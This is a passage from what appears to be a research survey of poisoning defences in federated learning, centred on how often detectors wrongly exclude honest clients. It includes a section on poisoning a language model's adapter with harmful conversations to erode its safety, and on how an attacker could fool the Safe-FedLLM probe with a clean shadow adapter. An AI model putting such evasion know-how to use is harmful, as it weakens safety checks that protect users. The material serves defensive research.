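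The test with 10 poisoned clients is better evidence of false exclusions. Multi-Krum averages the most central updates and requires the number of attackers in advance. It blocked the backdoor as well as the PCA-based method did and was 1.2 points more accurate (91.6 percent against 90.4). The difference is small, even though keeping only one cluster could have removed many honest clients. For example, if 90 honest clients form three equal clusters, the server discards 60 of them in that round.

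The loss also depended on how clearly the attackers stood out. In a test with 40 attackers who each planted part of a trigger, multiplying their updates by 100 raised the digit model's accuracy from 89.1 to 90.2 percent. The scaled updates were so far from the honest ones that the honest updates formed a single cluster, and the server could keep that whole cluster.

A simpler rule discards the smaller of two clusters. In 2024, researchers compared three detectors that use this rule with three other defences. The detectors used ordinary PCA, kernel PCA (which can follow curved patterns in the data) and robust PCA. The other defences were two robust averages (Krum and the median of each parameter) and CONTRA, which lowers the reputation of clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. The attackers amplified their updates but also trained them to stay close to honest ones. By default, 10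 of 100 clients were malicious, training lasted 20 rounds, and the data were moderately uneven.

With these settings, the attack never succeeded against any of the three PCA detectors on Fashion-MNIST. Across all four datasets, which also included census records and brain signals, the PCA detectors began to fail when 20 percent of clients were malicious. The other three defences began to fail at between 2 and 10 percent. When 40 percent were malicious, almost every attack succeeded against all six defences. The attackers were still a minority, so discarding the smaller cluster should have worked if the clusters had matched the honest and malicious groups. Evidently they often didn't, and k-means returns two clusters even when the clients don't form two groups.

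Uneven data made all the defences less reliable. On Fashion-MNIST, the model's accuracy, averaged over data splits from one or two classes per client to IID, was 77.3 percent with kernel PCA, 71.5 with ordinary PCA and 71.4 with robust PCA. Robust PCA's lack of improvement is not surprising, because that detector separates isolated corruption from the regular part of the updates and then looks for attackers only in the regular part. The published measures all describe the trained model, so they do not show how many honest clients any of the detectors removed.

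### Is the more uniform cluster the poisoned one?

*STAR-FL* also treats the more uniform of two clusters as poisoned. It adds a second check that compares each client's update with a running average of that client's earlier updates, because attackers who poison their data only in some rounds behave inconsistently. In every round, it decides which clients to treat as poisoned, though the second check has little history to use in the first round.

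The number of honest clients removed depends on how the server combines the two checks, which *STAR-FL* describes inconsistently. In the text, the server removes updates flagged by both checks, but in the published algorithm it keeps only clients that pass both, so it removes any client flagged by either. If each check wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest clients independently, the server would lose 1 percent of them under the rule in the text and 19 percent under the rule in the algorithm. *STAR-FL* does not report a false-exclusion rate that would resolve the inconsistency.

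Treating similar updates as a sign of poisoning flags the wrong clients when honest clients have similar data, for example hospitals in one chain that use the same scanners and serve similar patients. Honest clients with a lot of data are also at risk, because their updates contain less random noise and so resemble one another more.

A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They tested FoolsGold, which lowers the weight of clients with similar updates, on handwritten characters from different people. With 10 percent of clients poisoned, its accuracy was 66.5 percent, about ten points below the other four methods. They suspect that it penalised honest writers for resembling one another. *GShield* (2025), a detector that doesn't use PCA, makes the opposite assumption, that the largest and densest cluster is mostly honest. A large group of similar honest hospitals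 would pass *GShield*'s test and fail the one in *STAR-FL*, but so would a large group of colluding attackers.

*STAR-FL*'s measure of uniformity creates a further risk. It averages the cosine similarity of the clients' PCA scores, which measures how closely their directions from the origin agree. PCA normally centres the data, which puts the origin at the average, so a small group far from the average seems uniform because its members all lie in the same direction, even if they are widely scattered.

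For example, suppose 16 honest clients are centred at −1.25 on the first component and 4 honest clients from another region at 5. The two groups are equally varied, with the clients in each spread evenly over four points one unit from the group's centre. But the average similarity is 0.97 in the small group and 0.78 in the large one, so the server would exclude the four clients from the other region. *STAR-FL* rejects cluster size as a criterion because the smaller cluster isn't always malicious, but using average similarity can also exclude a cluster because it is small. RFLBAT avoids the problem by computing similarity from the original updates.

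For uneven data, *STAR-FL* drops its outlier filter and no longer fixes the number of clusters at two, to avoid excluding honest clients. Results still worsened as the clients' data became less alike. With 30 percent of clients malicious on Fashion-MNIST, lowering alpha from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced accuracy from 88 to 79 percent and raised the backdoor's success rate from 9 to 20 percent. Uneven data lower accuracy even without a defence, and there is no undefended run at these settings, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from excluding honest clients.

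Other experiments suggest that the clustering may not be essential. *STAR-FL* also changes the averaging rule, reversing the step for any parameter on which the clients' updates disagree in sign. On Fashion-MNIST with 10 percent of clients malicious, this change alone held the backdoor's success rate to 1.3 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the complete system. On CIFAR-10, adding the filters lowered the rate from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. Both differences are small, and the results have no error bars.

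### How much of the detection comes from PCA?

In *SecureFed*, Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025) measured PCA's contribution by removing it from a larger system. They simulated 20 clients with IID shares of a public dataset of handwritten digits. Between 30 and 48 percent of the clients flipped the labels of one class, and training lasted only three rounds.

In every round, the server reduces the clients' updates to five principal components and clusters them with k-means, which gives each client $c$ an anomaly score $A_c$. It then adds each client's update to a temporary copy of the shared model and measures the loss $L_c$ of that copy on validation data. Kavuri and colleagues call these data synthetic, but in the experiments they used another public set of handwritten digits. The server combines the results into a trust score:

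$$T_c = a\left(1 - \frac{A_c}{\tau}\right) + b\left(1 - \frac{L_c}{L_{\max}}\right) + g\,\frac{G_c}{G_{\max}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold calibrated on the validation data, $G_c$ is the size of the client's update, and $a$, $b$ and $g$ are weights. Two cut-offs on the score divide clients into zones of high, uncertain and low trust. The server gives each zone a different weight in the average instead of excluding suspects outright.

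The last term is a strange choice because it rewards large updates. An attacker that scaled up its update would gain trust unless the validation loss revealed the attack. An honest client with little left to learn would lose trust because its update was small.

The full system raised accuracy from 84.4 to 92.5 percent when 48 percent of clients were malicious, but by only 0.4 points when 30 percent were. The next table gives the results when Kavuri and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time.

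| Version | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75% | 92.5% |
| Without PCA | 66.75% | 91.6% |
| Without validation data | 38.25% | 88.5% |
| Yes-or-no filter in place of trust zones | 45.05% | 89.3% |

Removing PCA lowered detection by 8 points and accuracy by less than 1 point, while removing the validation data lowered detection by 37 points and accuracy by 4. PCA therefore helped a little in this experiment, but most of the system's success came from testing each client's update on trusted examples. A server that has such examples can run this test without PCA.

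The yes-or-no filter, which is closest to outright exclusion, was 3.2 points less accurate than the trust zones. That favours graded weights, but the filter also detected far fewer poisoned clients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of excluding clients. Kavuri and colleagues don't report how many honest clients were wrongly excluded. Without that number, the detection rate is hard to interpret, because a server that flagged every client would score 100 percent. They acknowledge that an unusual update is a less reliable sign of malice when clients' data differ, a case they did not test.

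### Language models: a detector trained on labelled updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) use labelled examples in *Safe-FedLLM*, whereas the PCA methods look for patterns without labels. Their clients fine-tune a language model by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and send only the adapter. Malicious clients train on harmful conversations, which makes the shared model more likely to answer dangerous requests.

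Before federated training starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and labels their adapter updates. It then trains a linear probe on these updates. The probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an update by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability that the client is malicious. It uses only the adapter changes in the model's first layer, scaled to unit length so that only their direction matters. Like Waffle, it classifies each client separately and doesn't need an honest majority.

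The real federation has ten clients, three of which take part in each of 100 rounds. The server lowers the weight of suspicious clients instead of removing them. The defence has three versions. The first applies the probe at each step of a client's training, and the second applies it to the finished update. In the third, each client trains a second, "shadow" adapter that the server uses only for detection. The table shows the share of honest updates that the probe flagged for one pair of datasets, BeaverTails (harmful conversations) and LMSYS-Chat (ordinary ones), with the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

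| Malicious clients | Each training step | Finished update | Shadow adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.2% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 40% | 11.7% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 13.8% | 0% |

These are the only published false-alarm rates among the studies here that screen updates, and they come from a detector that doesn't use PCA. The figures for finished updates are consistent with a total of 60, which is what three clients per round produce in 20 rounds. In the 20 percent case, the probe would then have flagged 6 of 46 honest updates. Because the rates count updates rather than clients, they don't show whether those six were spread among the eight honest clients or all came from one client that was flagged every time, which would be much worse for that client.

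When 30 percent of clients were malicious, the model responded safely to 52 percent of harmful requests under plain averaging. The rate was 89 percent when the probe checked each step, 84 percent when the probe checked finished updates, and 92 percent with the shadow adapter. With no malicious clients, it was 91 percent.

Tao and colleagues plot harmful and ordinary updates as clearly separate groups, using PCA combined with linear discriminant analysis. Because linear discriminant analysis uses the labels to choose directions that separate the groups, the plot doesn't establish that PCA alone would find the difference. Their closest test of unsupervised PCA is DnC, an existing defence that removes the updates with extreme scores on a leading principal component. On Llama with another set of harmful conversations, DnC raised safe responses only from 53 to 58 percent, compared with 92.5 percent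 for the shadow adapter.

DnC did better on a second language model, Qwen2.5 7B, where it reached 81 percent on BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat. That was higher than the two probe versions without a shadow adapter (70 and 69 percent) but well below the version with one (98 percent). The small federation also put DnC at a disadvantage, because three updates per round give PCA hardly any basis for determining what is normal. When three of ten clients are malicious, attackers also outnumber honest clients in 18 percent of rounds. The probe's standard for what is normal comes from the earlier simulation instead.

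That advantage depends on the simulation matching the federation. All clients must start from the same random adapter that the server used to train the probe, and a probe trained for one language model may fail on another. Because the shadow adapter plays no part in the shared model, a malicious client could also train it on harmless conversations and train its real adapter on harmful ones, much as an attacker can send Waffle a clean summary.

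### Evidence from the first round and from later rounds

The PCA studies don't report how many honest clients they would lose by permanently excluding suspects after the first round. Most of them reassess the clients in each round and report only the final model's accuracy or the attack's success.

PCA probably detects label flipping better later in training. Relabelling a cat as a dog changes the error at each of the two affected outputs by exactly 1 at every stage of training. But in the first round, an untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so it is wrong about all the other images as well, and ordinary differences between clients are at their largest. Jebreel and colleagues expect these other errors to fade as the model learns, while the conflict over the flipped class remains. The trust scores in Kavuri and colleagues fit this explanation, since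 honest clients moved into the high-trust zone gradually and some malicious ones reached the low-trust zone only after the first round.

By contrast, the probe, a classifier trained in advance, steadily lost precision on ordinary adapter updates during training, because the shared model moved away from the state in which the probe had learned to recognise malicious updates. Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's weight after round 20 in the two versions without a shadow adapter. The shadow adapter stays separate from the shared model, so its updates still look like early ones. Its near-perfect results suggest that early updates can be very informative when the server has labelled examples to compare them with.

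In an initial series of "safe rounds", *GShield* records the average similarity of clients in the largest, densest cluster and how much that similarity varies. It later excludes clients whose similarity falls too far outside this range. This gives the server a baseline for normal behaviour without labelled data, but attackers who dominate that cluster during the safe rounds would set that baseline.

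Delaying the exclusion of poisoned clients may do little harm when the attack is plain label flipping. Tolpegin and colleagues let malicious clients take part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds. The model usually recovered soon afterwards, although a few runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds, and its final accuracy on the attacked class was about the same as without poisoning. Attackers in the last round did far more damage. When coats were relabelled as shirts, the final model correctly classified 51.5 percent of coats if at least one attacker took part in that round and 89.6 percent if none did.

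A server facing this attack could therefore admit everyone, collect several updates from each client and exclude suspects well before training ends. If it picks five of 50 clients at random each round, it would have to wait for updates anyway, because about a third of the clients will not have sent any after ten rounds.

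## Experiments that compare removing clients with keeping them

A model can lose good data in two ways when the server removes clients. The server may exclude an honest client by mistake, or it may correctly exclude a poisoned client whose data were mostly sound or could have been repaired. A perfect detector would prevent only the first kind of loss. Few experiments measure either kind, and most of those that do also change something else in the training.

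### Expelling a fixed share of clients in every iteration

Tabatabai, Mohammed and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Federated Learning to Exclude Clients with Poisoned Data*, counted the honest clients that a server lost while removing every poisoned one. Their method uses cosine similarity, not PCA. The server divides the clients at random into clusters and gives each cluster an image network with a randomly chosen design. After four rounds of training, each client's model and the cluster's shared model classify the same small set of images, and the server expels the 20 percent of clients whose predictions agree least with the shared model's. It then dissolves the cluster whose predictions are furthest from the average of all clusters and moves its clients to the cluster closest to that average. Repeating these steps for seven iterations reduces eight clusters to one.

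The clients held images of handwritten characters. In the run below, 160 of the 400 clients had images altered slightly to mislead a classifier. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Iteration | Poisoned clients expelled | Honest clients expelled | Poisoned share of those expelled | Poisoned share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 56 | 30% | 43% |
| 2 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 41% |
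| 3 | 37 | 11 | 77% | 33% |
| 4 | 31 | 9 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 63% | 13% |
| 6 | 16 | 10 | 62% | 1% |
| 7 | 1 | 20 | 5% | 0% |

The first cut did worse than chance, removing 24 poisoned clients among the 80 it expelled. Expelling 80 at random would have removed about 32 poisoned clients, and 24 or fewer only about 3 percent of the time. A server that screened once, at the start, would have lost almost a quarter of its honest clients and ended up with a slightly higher poisoned share than before. Tabatabai and colleagues say the models needed more training. It may also matter that each client held only two of the 62 classes, so an honest client's model could easily differ from the shared one after a few rounds.

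At the last cut, only one poisoned client remained, but the server had to fill its quota, so it also expelled 20 honest clients. The rows add up to 151 honest clients expelled and 89 left, while the paper's text gives 130 and 110. The text seems to describe the federation just before the last cut.

With 40 percent of clients poisoned, accuracy barely fell under this method but fell severely under ordinary federated training. However, the method also chooses the best of several network designs, and it was more accurate than ordinary training even when no clients were poisoned and the server expelled nobody. The accuracy results therefore don't show how expelling so many honest clients affected accuracy. Tabatabai and colleagues suggest that these clients had poor data, but their only evidence is that the server expelled them.

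### Honest clients removed from a trained model

In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed one honest client to test the effect of a false alarm. Their method is for attackers that the server discovers only after they have influenced the model. It finds the parameters on which the suspected clients differ most from the others, giving more weight to parameters with large values, and sets a small percentage of them to zero. The remaining clients then retrain the model for a few rounds.

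In the false-alarm test, the server removed an honest client and left the real attackers in the federation. The images came from CIFAR-10, and the uneven split used an alpha of 1.

| Clients before removal | Data | Test accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on the removed client's images, before and after | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 4 malicious | IID | 76%, 76% | 99%, 86% | 2 |
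| 20, of which 9 malicious | IID | 75%, 74% | 98%, 83% | 3 |
| 10, of which 4 malicious | Uneven | 75%, 74% | 91%, 80% | 2 |
| 20, of which 9 malicious | Uneven | 75%, 73% | 87%, 82% | 5 |

Retraining restores most of the model's accuracy, but the honest client remains excluded. Accuracy on that client's own images drops by 5 to 15 points, more than on the test images. Part of that drop is probably harmless, because the model had trained on the client's images and partly memorised them. Romandini and colleagues would have needed new images from the same client to find out how well the model would work for it in future.

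Excluding a client before training may also harm the model more than this test shows, because the model then never learns from the client's images. In the test, the model did better on those images than on the test images even after the client was removed, which Romandini and colleagues take as a sign that it had kept some of what it learned from them.

*FedRecover* (2022) removes far more honest clients, up to half of them. Its main experiment divides images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. It then removes the clients that the detector flagged and compares a fast recovery method with retraining from scratch. The two methods had nearly the same error at every false-positive rate, but both had lost the same honest clients, so the similarity doesn't show how much removing them affected the error. Digits are also an easy test, because half of the honest clients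 would still hold about 24,000 images, which is plenty for learning to recognise ten digits.

### Correcting wrong labels instead of removing clients

A clinic that mislabels 30 percent of its scans still has correct labels for the other 70 percent, and all the scans are undamaged. In *FedSIR*, Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) therefore kept such clients and tried to correct their labels. In *OCT-FedSIR*, Gholami, Ali and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sectional scans of the retina, and compared it with removing the clients.

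To find the clients with wrong labels, each client trains a network on its own data and collects the network's internal features for all images with a given label. It then computes the leading direction of those features by singular value decomposition, which is PCA without centring. Correctly labelled diseases should have clearly different directions, and wrong labels make the directions more similar. For example, if the features of two diseases point 60 degrees apart, their similarity, measured as the cosine of the angle, is 0.5. If the client then swaps 40 percent of the labels in each class, the leading directions are only 19 degrees apart and the similarity rises to 0.94.

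The client sends the server the mean, the mean square and the maximum of these similarities. The server splits the clients into two groups and treats the group with lower similarity as clean. The original version did not use the maximum. On the eye scans, its F1 score for recognising clean clients was between 69 and 75 percent when label errors followed a pattern, such as confusing neighbouring grades of severity, mostly because it accepted clients with wrong labels. The adapted version also balances the classes before it computes the directions, and it made no mistakes in any of the 117 conditions tested.

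The clean clients then provide a reference for each disease, made up of its typical direction and a set of directions that its images hardly use. A flagged client relabels a scan only if both parts of the reference indicate the same disease. The flagged client continues training on the corrected labels and the shared model's predictions, and the server reduces that client's weight according to its distance from the nearest clean client.

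The experiments covered three tasks: distinguishing three retinal diseases and healthy eyes from one another, grading diabetic retinopathy, and detecting geographic atrophy, a loss of retinal tissue. Between 30 and 90 percent of the labels at corrupted clients were wrong. The figures for each task combine the published averages for random and patterned label errors.

| Treatment of clients with wrong labels | Retinal disease (30 clients) | Diabetic retinopathy (20 clients) | Geographic atrophy (5 clients) | All conditions |
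|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, plain averaging | 62.6% | 63.4% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Removed | 82.6% | 81.9% | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Corrected and kept | 94.2% | 88.9% | 77.0% | 86.7% |
| None needed, all labels correct | 99.0% | 94.5% | 81.9% | 91.8% |

The detector made no mistakes, so false exclusions did not cause the 9.3-point gap between removal and correction. Relabelling restored 77 percent of the wrong labels and damaged 3.5 percent of the correct ones. Without relabelling, the rest of the system, which kept the clients with reduced weight, reached 79.5 percent. That was only two points better than removal, so most of the gain came from relabelling.

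These conditions put removal at a large disadvantage because few clients had clean labels: 3 of 30 in the retinal disease task, 2 of 20 in the retinopathy task, and 1 or 2 of 5 in the atrophy task. The gap would probably be smaller in a more typical federation, where the server would lose far less data by removing, say, 10 percent of its clients instead of 90 percent.

### When removal beats keeping everyone

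The averages do not show how much the benefit of removing clients depends on the share of wrong labels. By a count of the published results, plain averaging with every client kept was more accurate than removal in 45 of the 117 conditions. In the retinal disease task with an alpha of 2, removal reached 86.4 percent accuracy when errors were random. Plain averaging reached 89.4 percent when 60 percent of the labels were wrong at 27 of the 30 clients, but it fell to 77.9 percent when 70 percent were wrong and to 22 percent when 80 percent were.

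This collapse happens when the correct label is no longer the most common one for its class. If a client spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong classes, that happens only once more than 75 percent of the labels are wrong. If all the errors for a class go to one other class, the threshold is 50 percent. With errors of this second, patterned kind, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 95.3 percent at a 40 percent error share to 80.8 percent at 50 percent and 34.3 percent at 60 percent. A moderate number of random errors may therefore not justify excluding any clients.

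Removal beat correction in six conditions, all with 80 or 90 percent of the labels wrong. In five of them the clients' data were also uneven, at an alpha of 0.5 or 0.1, and in the sixth the margin was within the error bars. The atrophy results deserve less weight than the rest, because a model that always predicted atrophy would be right on about 73 percent of the scans in that dataset, which is more accurate than the average model trained after removal.

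The removal results also provide some unintended evidence about false exclusions. The model trained on three clean clients would have been the same if the other 27 had been honest, because it never used their data. Comparing it with the model trained on 30 clean clients therefore gives a rough estimate of the effect of excluding 90 percent of honest clients at random. The three-client model scored about 13 points lower at an alpha of 2. At an alpha of 0.1, it scored 27 points lower in the runs with random errors and 17 points lower in the runs with patterned errors. The wrong labels weren't in its training data, so the ten-point difference probably depends on which three clients were left. When clients' data are very uneven, the number of exclusions alone doesn't reliably predict how much performance will fall.

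Gholami and colleagues warn that real clinics may be harder to sort than simulated ones, because simulations don't vary scanners, patients and labelling habits all at once. Their similarity measure detects mixed classes, so it can't distinguish a client that swapped two labels completely from an honest one. Each client relabels its own scans, so the method can help a careless clinic but can't force an attacker to cooperate.

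### The objection that unusual groups go first

False exclusions are unlikely to affect all clients equally. In *Fair Detection of Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), Singh, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues address the risk that defences exclude minorities whose data differ legitimately from the majority's. In the earlier hospital calculation, excluding such a group could cancel the benefit of removing every poisoned client. The group would also lose its influence over a model that its members might still have to use. Patients have no say in whether their clinic is excluded, yet a diagnostic model trained without their data may well work worst for them.

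Excluding only data that hurt the model can still favour the majority, because a server usually measures harm as disagreement with other clients or as error on its own validation data. OCT-FedSIR avoids some of this problem by comparing a client's classes with one another. Gholami and colleagues still caution that a referral centre with an unusual mix of diseases can have reliable labels. A clinic that treats only one disease has no pair of classes to compare, so the original FedSIR leaves it out of the identification step.

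Singh and colleagues proposed two remedies, which Tabatabai and colleagues summarise. In the first, clients who consider themselves part of a minority tell their peers relevant attributes, such as gender or ethnicity, so that a defence can take the group into account. This requires people to reveal sensitive facts in a system meant to protect their privacy, and an attacker could falsely claim to belong to the group. The second models the clients' updates as a mixture of several Gaussian groups. A minority with enough members can then form its own group without revealing anything further, but a single unusual hospital would still stand alone.

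### Down-weighting, probation and appeal

A server can reduce a suspect's weight instead of removing it. *FL-Defender* compares the directions of the clients' last-layer updates, reduces the similarities to two principal components and measures how closely each client agrees with the median client. It adds up these scores over the rounds and gives the lowest quarter of clients a weight of zero. With 20 honest clients and no attackers, this ignores about five honest clients in each round, yet overall accuracy stayed within one point of plain averaging in all three tests, two on CIFAR-10 images and one on film reviews. A client can regain its weight later, but because the scores accumulate, one that starts badly or always looks unusual could be effectively excluded for most of the training.

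Down-weighting can also reduce accuracy on one class far more than it reduces overall accuracy. The same experiments included FoolsGold, which penalises clients for sending similar updates. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images with no attackers, its overall accuracy was 73.9 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for plain averaging. Its accuracy on dogs was 52.9 percent, compared with 66.7 percent.

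FedSIR measures a flagged client's distance from the nearest clean client rather than from the average, because Gholami and colleagues expect a useful update to resemble only some of the clean ones. An unusual hospital therefore keeps most of its weight if just one hospital in the clean group is similar to it. In the version for eye scans, even the most distant flagged client keeps 37 percent of the weight it would have had as a clean client.

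The server could also put a suspected client on probation, leaving its updates out of the average but still collecting and checking them, and readmit the client if they looked normal. This would use bandwidth and the client's computing time. Probation would probably have helped in the run by Tabatabai and colleagues, where the evidence was misleading in the first iteration but fairly good by the third. It would help less with a hospital whose patients are always unusual.

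Such a hospital needs a way to appeal using evidence from outside the detector. An independent specialist could relabel 20 scans that the server picks at random, and the server would exclude the hospital only if at least four of its original labels were wrong. If labeling errors are independent, a hospital with 5 percent wrong labels would pass 98 percent of the time, and one with 30 percent would fail 89 percent of the time. This is feasible for 20 hospitals but not for millions of phones, and like any check on data, it would miss forged updates. But it doesn't depend on whether the hospital's patients resemble those at other hospitals. Gholami and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a sign of a possible data problem, which would allow such a check.

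These experiments don't test probation or appeal, so the case for both rests on reasoning.

### The missing experiment

No study described here removes known numbers of honest clients, both at random and by group, while keeping everything else the same. *FedRecover* comes closest, but its false-positive test doesn't compare removing a group with removing the same number of unrelated clients. Waffle's 4.8-point loss on CIFAR-100 was a by-product of a detector that failed, and the clients the detector excluded were nearly identical to those it kept.

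A suitable experiment could start with 100 honest clients whose data come from identifiable sources, such as hospitals in different regions, and remove 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of them before training. One set of runs would remove clients at random. The other would remove clients from the same region or those with the most extreme scores on the first principal component. All runs would use the same network, starting parameters, number of rounds and computation per round. Ten repetitions of each combination, plus ten runs with no clients removed, would make 110 runs, about half as many as Tabatabai and colleagues carried out.

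Besides accuracy on a common test set, the experiment should report results by group on test data set aside from every client, including those it removes. A further control could keep all 100 clients but delete as many examples as removal does, spread evenly across them. Comparing this control with the removal runs would separate the effect of having less data from the effect of losing particular clients.

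The error formula given earlier predicts that removing clients at random does little harm at first, while removing a group does harm that grows with the square of the shift it causes. If the two curves turned out to be close together, the fairness objection would matter much less in practice for that kind of data. A detector's false-positive rate would be a poor measure of the harm it does if the curves were far apart. Repeating the runs with a known number of poisoned clients, first admitted and then removed, would show how many honest clients a server could lose before admitting everyone became the better choice.

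## Experiments that vary how closely poisoned clients resemble honest ones

Poisoned clients become harder to detect when the poison is milder or when honest clients differ more from one another. Either change reduces the separation between the two groups.

### Clients whose data are only partly corrupted

In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) divided CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, among ten clients. They corrupted two to eight of the clients with either random wrong labels or noisy images, but altered only 20, 40 or 60 percent of each corrupted client's samples.

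The experiments compared two kinds of signal, neither of which uses PCA. One is the model's uncertainty about an image, measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. The other compares the model's prediction with the label the client supplied, using the loss for a single image and the error rate for a whole client. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a signal ranks a random corrupted client or image above a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

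| Corruption and signal | Clients, CIFAR-10 | Clients, SVHN | Images within a client, CIFAR-10 | Images within a client, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, entropy | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Wrong labels, supplied label | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Noise, entropy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Noise, supplied label | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Entropy can't identify wrongly labelled images because it doesn't depend on the labels. The model still assigns a high probability to "cat" for a picture of a cat, whatever label the client gives it. Noise changes the image itself, so it affects both signals, but only weakly for a single image. Averaging over all of a client's images makes the effect much clearer.

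A client-level score also picks up differences unrelated to corruption. When Scott and colleagues ranked the same clients in runs without corruption, the AUC still ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10. Some of the clients chosen for corruption would therefore have looked suspicious anyway.

Corrupted clients were easier to detect when more of their data was corrupted. With four corrupted clients on CIFAR-10, the AUC for detecting noisy clients by entropy rose from 0.85 when 20 percent of their images were noisy to 0.95 when 60 percent were. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold midway between the group means would wrongly flag about 23 percent of honest clients at the lower noise level and 12 percent at the higher one. For clients with wrong labels, the AUC for detection by error rate rose from 0.92 to 0.99. Under the same assumptions, the share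 of honest clients wrongly flagged would fall from about 16 percent to 5 percent.

Individual mislabeled images became harder to detect as the share of wrong labels grew. With eight corrupted clients on CIFAR-10, the loss separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.85 when 20 percent were wrong and 0.70 when 60 percent were. The model had probably begun to learn the wrong labels, which lowered the loss on them.

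All these figures come from the last ten of 50 rounds, so they don't show what a server could detect at the start of training. Clients also compute the scores themselves, so the method is better suited to detecting faulty clients than dishonest ones, which could report false scores.

### Poison that imitates honest data

An attacker can make poisoned data resemble clean data. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, generated poisoned images that statistically resemble a client's own data. In tests on five image datasets, this poison was generally much harder to detect than that of other attacks. They argue that it defeats defences that reduce the clients' models to a few dimensions and then look for outliers. Their examples include DnC and Tolpegin and colleagues' two-component PCA.

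Their own defence instead examines the history of each client's models, because the generated data was consistent in a way a detector can use. A server that screens clients only once, at the start, has no such history.

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also uses past rounds, but with PCA. The server fits PCA to the last 50 averaged updates, since the current round's updates may include poisoned ones. It projects each new update onto these components and keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours. Of these, it discards any with an unusually large remainder (the part of the update that the components can't reproduce) and averages the others. The method assumes that honest training follows a few main directions and that poisoned updates depart from them.

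Tripathi and colleagues conclude that some poisoned updates do not depart from these directions, including those from label flipping, backdoors and the min-max attack, which shifts each parameter by an amount within the normal variation of honest updates. They tested the method on very uneven CIFAR-10 data (an alpha of 0.1), with ten clients per round. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds. Every column except the first has two attackers, and in the last column they shape their updates to fit the components.

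| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Min-max | Attack designed to evade PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| DnC | 51.6% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.4% | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, excludes no client. Under label flipping, it was 18 percentage points more accurate than SpectralKrum, but it was also 13 points more accurate without an attack. Most of the gap therefore comes from how SpectralKrum treats honest updates. If the server allows for two attackers, the neighbour rule keeps only six of ten updates, so it drops at least two honest ones per round even when it removes both attackers' updates.

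The limit on the remainder probably excludes additional honest updates. The server sets that limit from past averages, which contain less individual variation than a single client's update, so an ordinary honest update can exceed it.

The results only weakly support the claim that updates trained on flipped labels resemble honest ones under PCA. Tripathi and colleagues report neither the size of the remainders nor the number of attackers caught. SpectralKrum was also more accurate under two of the attacks than with no attack, so differences of a few points may mean little. DnC, which applies PCA to the current round, lost only about one point of accuracy under label flipping, but so did the rules that don't use PCA. The two attackers may therefore have done little damage.

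SpectralKrum's published settings also conflict. The server stores 50 averages and discards the longest tenth and the shortest tenth, which leaves 40, too few to define the 50 components the method requires. According to the description, the server should then use the median of each parameter instead. But SpectralKrum's results differ from those of the median, so the experiments must have followed some other rule.

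### When honest clients differ more

Scott and colleagues also varied the differences among honest clients. Lowering alpha from 1.0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 reduced the AUC for detecting noisy clients by entropy from 0.92 to 0.76. Under the same normal assumption, the share of honest clients wrongly flagged would rise from 16 to 31 percent. The error rate on supplied labels was more reliable, with its AUC for detecting wrong labels falling only from 1.00 to 0.91.

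*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall at two levels of heterogeneity. Its method, FedLAW, uses learned client weights instead of PCA. The server learns each weight by checking how a training step with the current weights affects the clients' losses. It also forces a set number of weights to zero, which excludes those clients. The weights usually settle within the first 20 of 200 or 400 rounds, so this is close to early exclusion.

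The experiments divided 200 clients into ten groups, one for each class. Each group received 60 or 90 percent of the images of its class, and the other groups shared the rest. The table shows results with 80 malicious clients. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Attack and images | Precision, 60% split | Precision, 90% split | Recall, 60% split | Recall, 90% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, MNIST | 99.0% | 92.1% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
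| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 95.4% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Reversed gradient, MNIST | 88.0% | 89.9% | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| Reversed gradient, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Backdoor, MNIST | 97.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |

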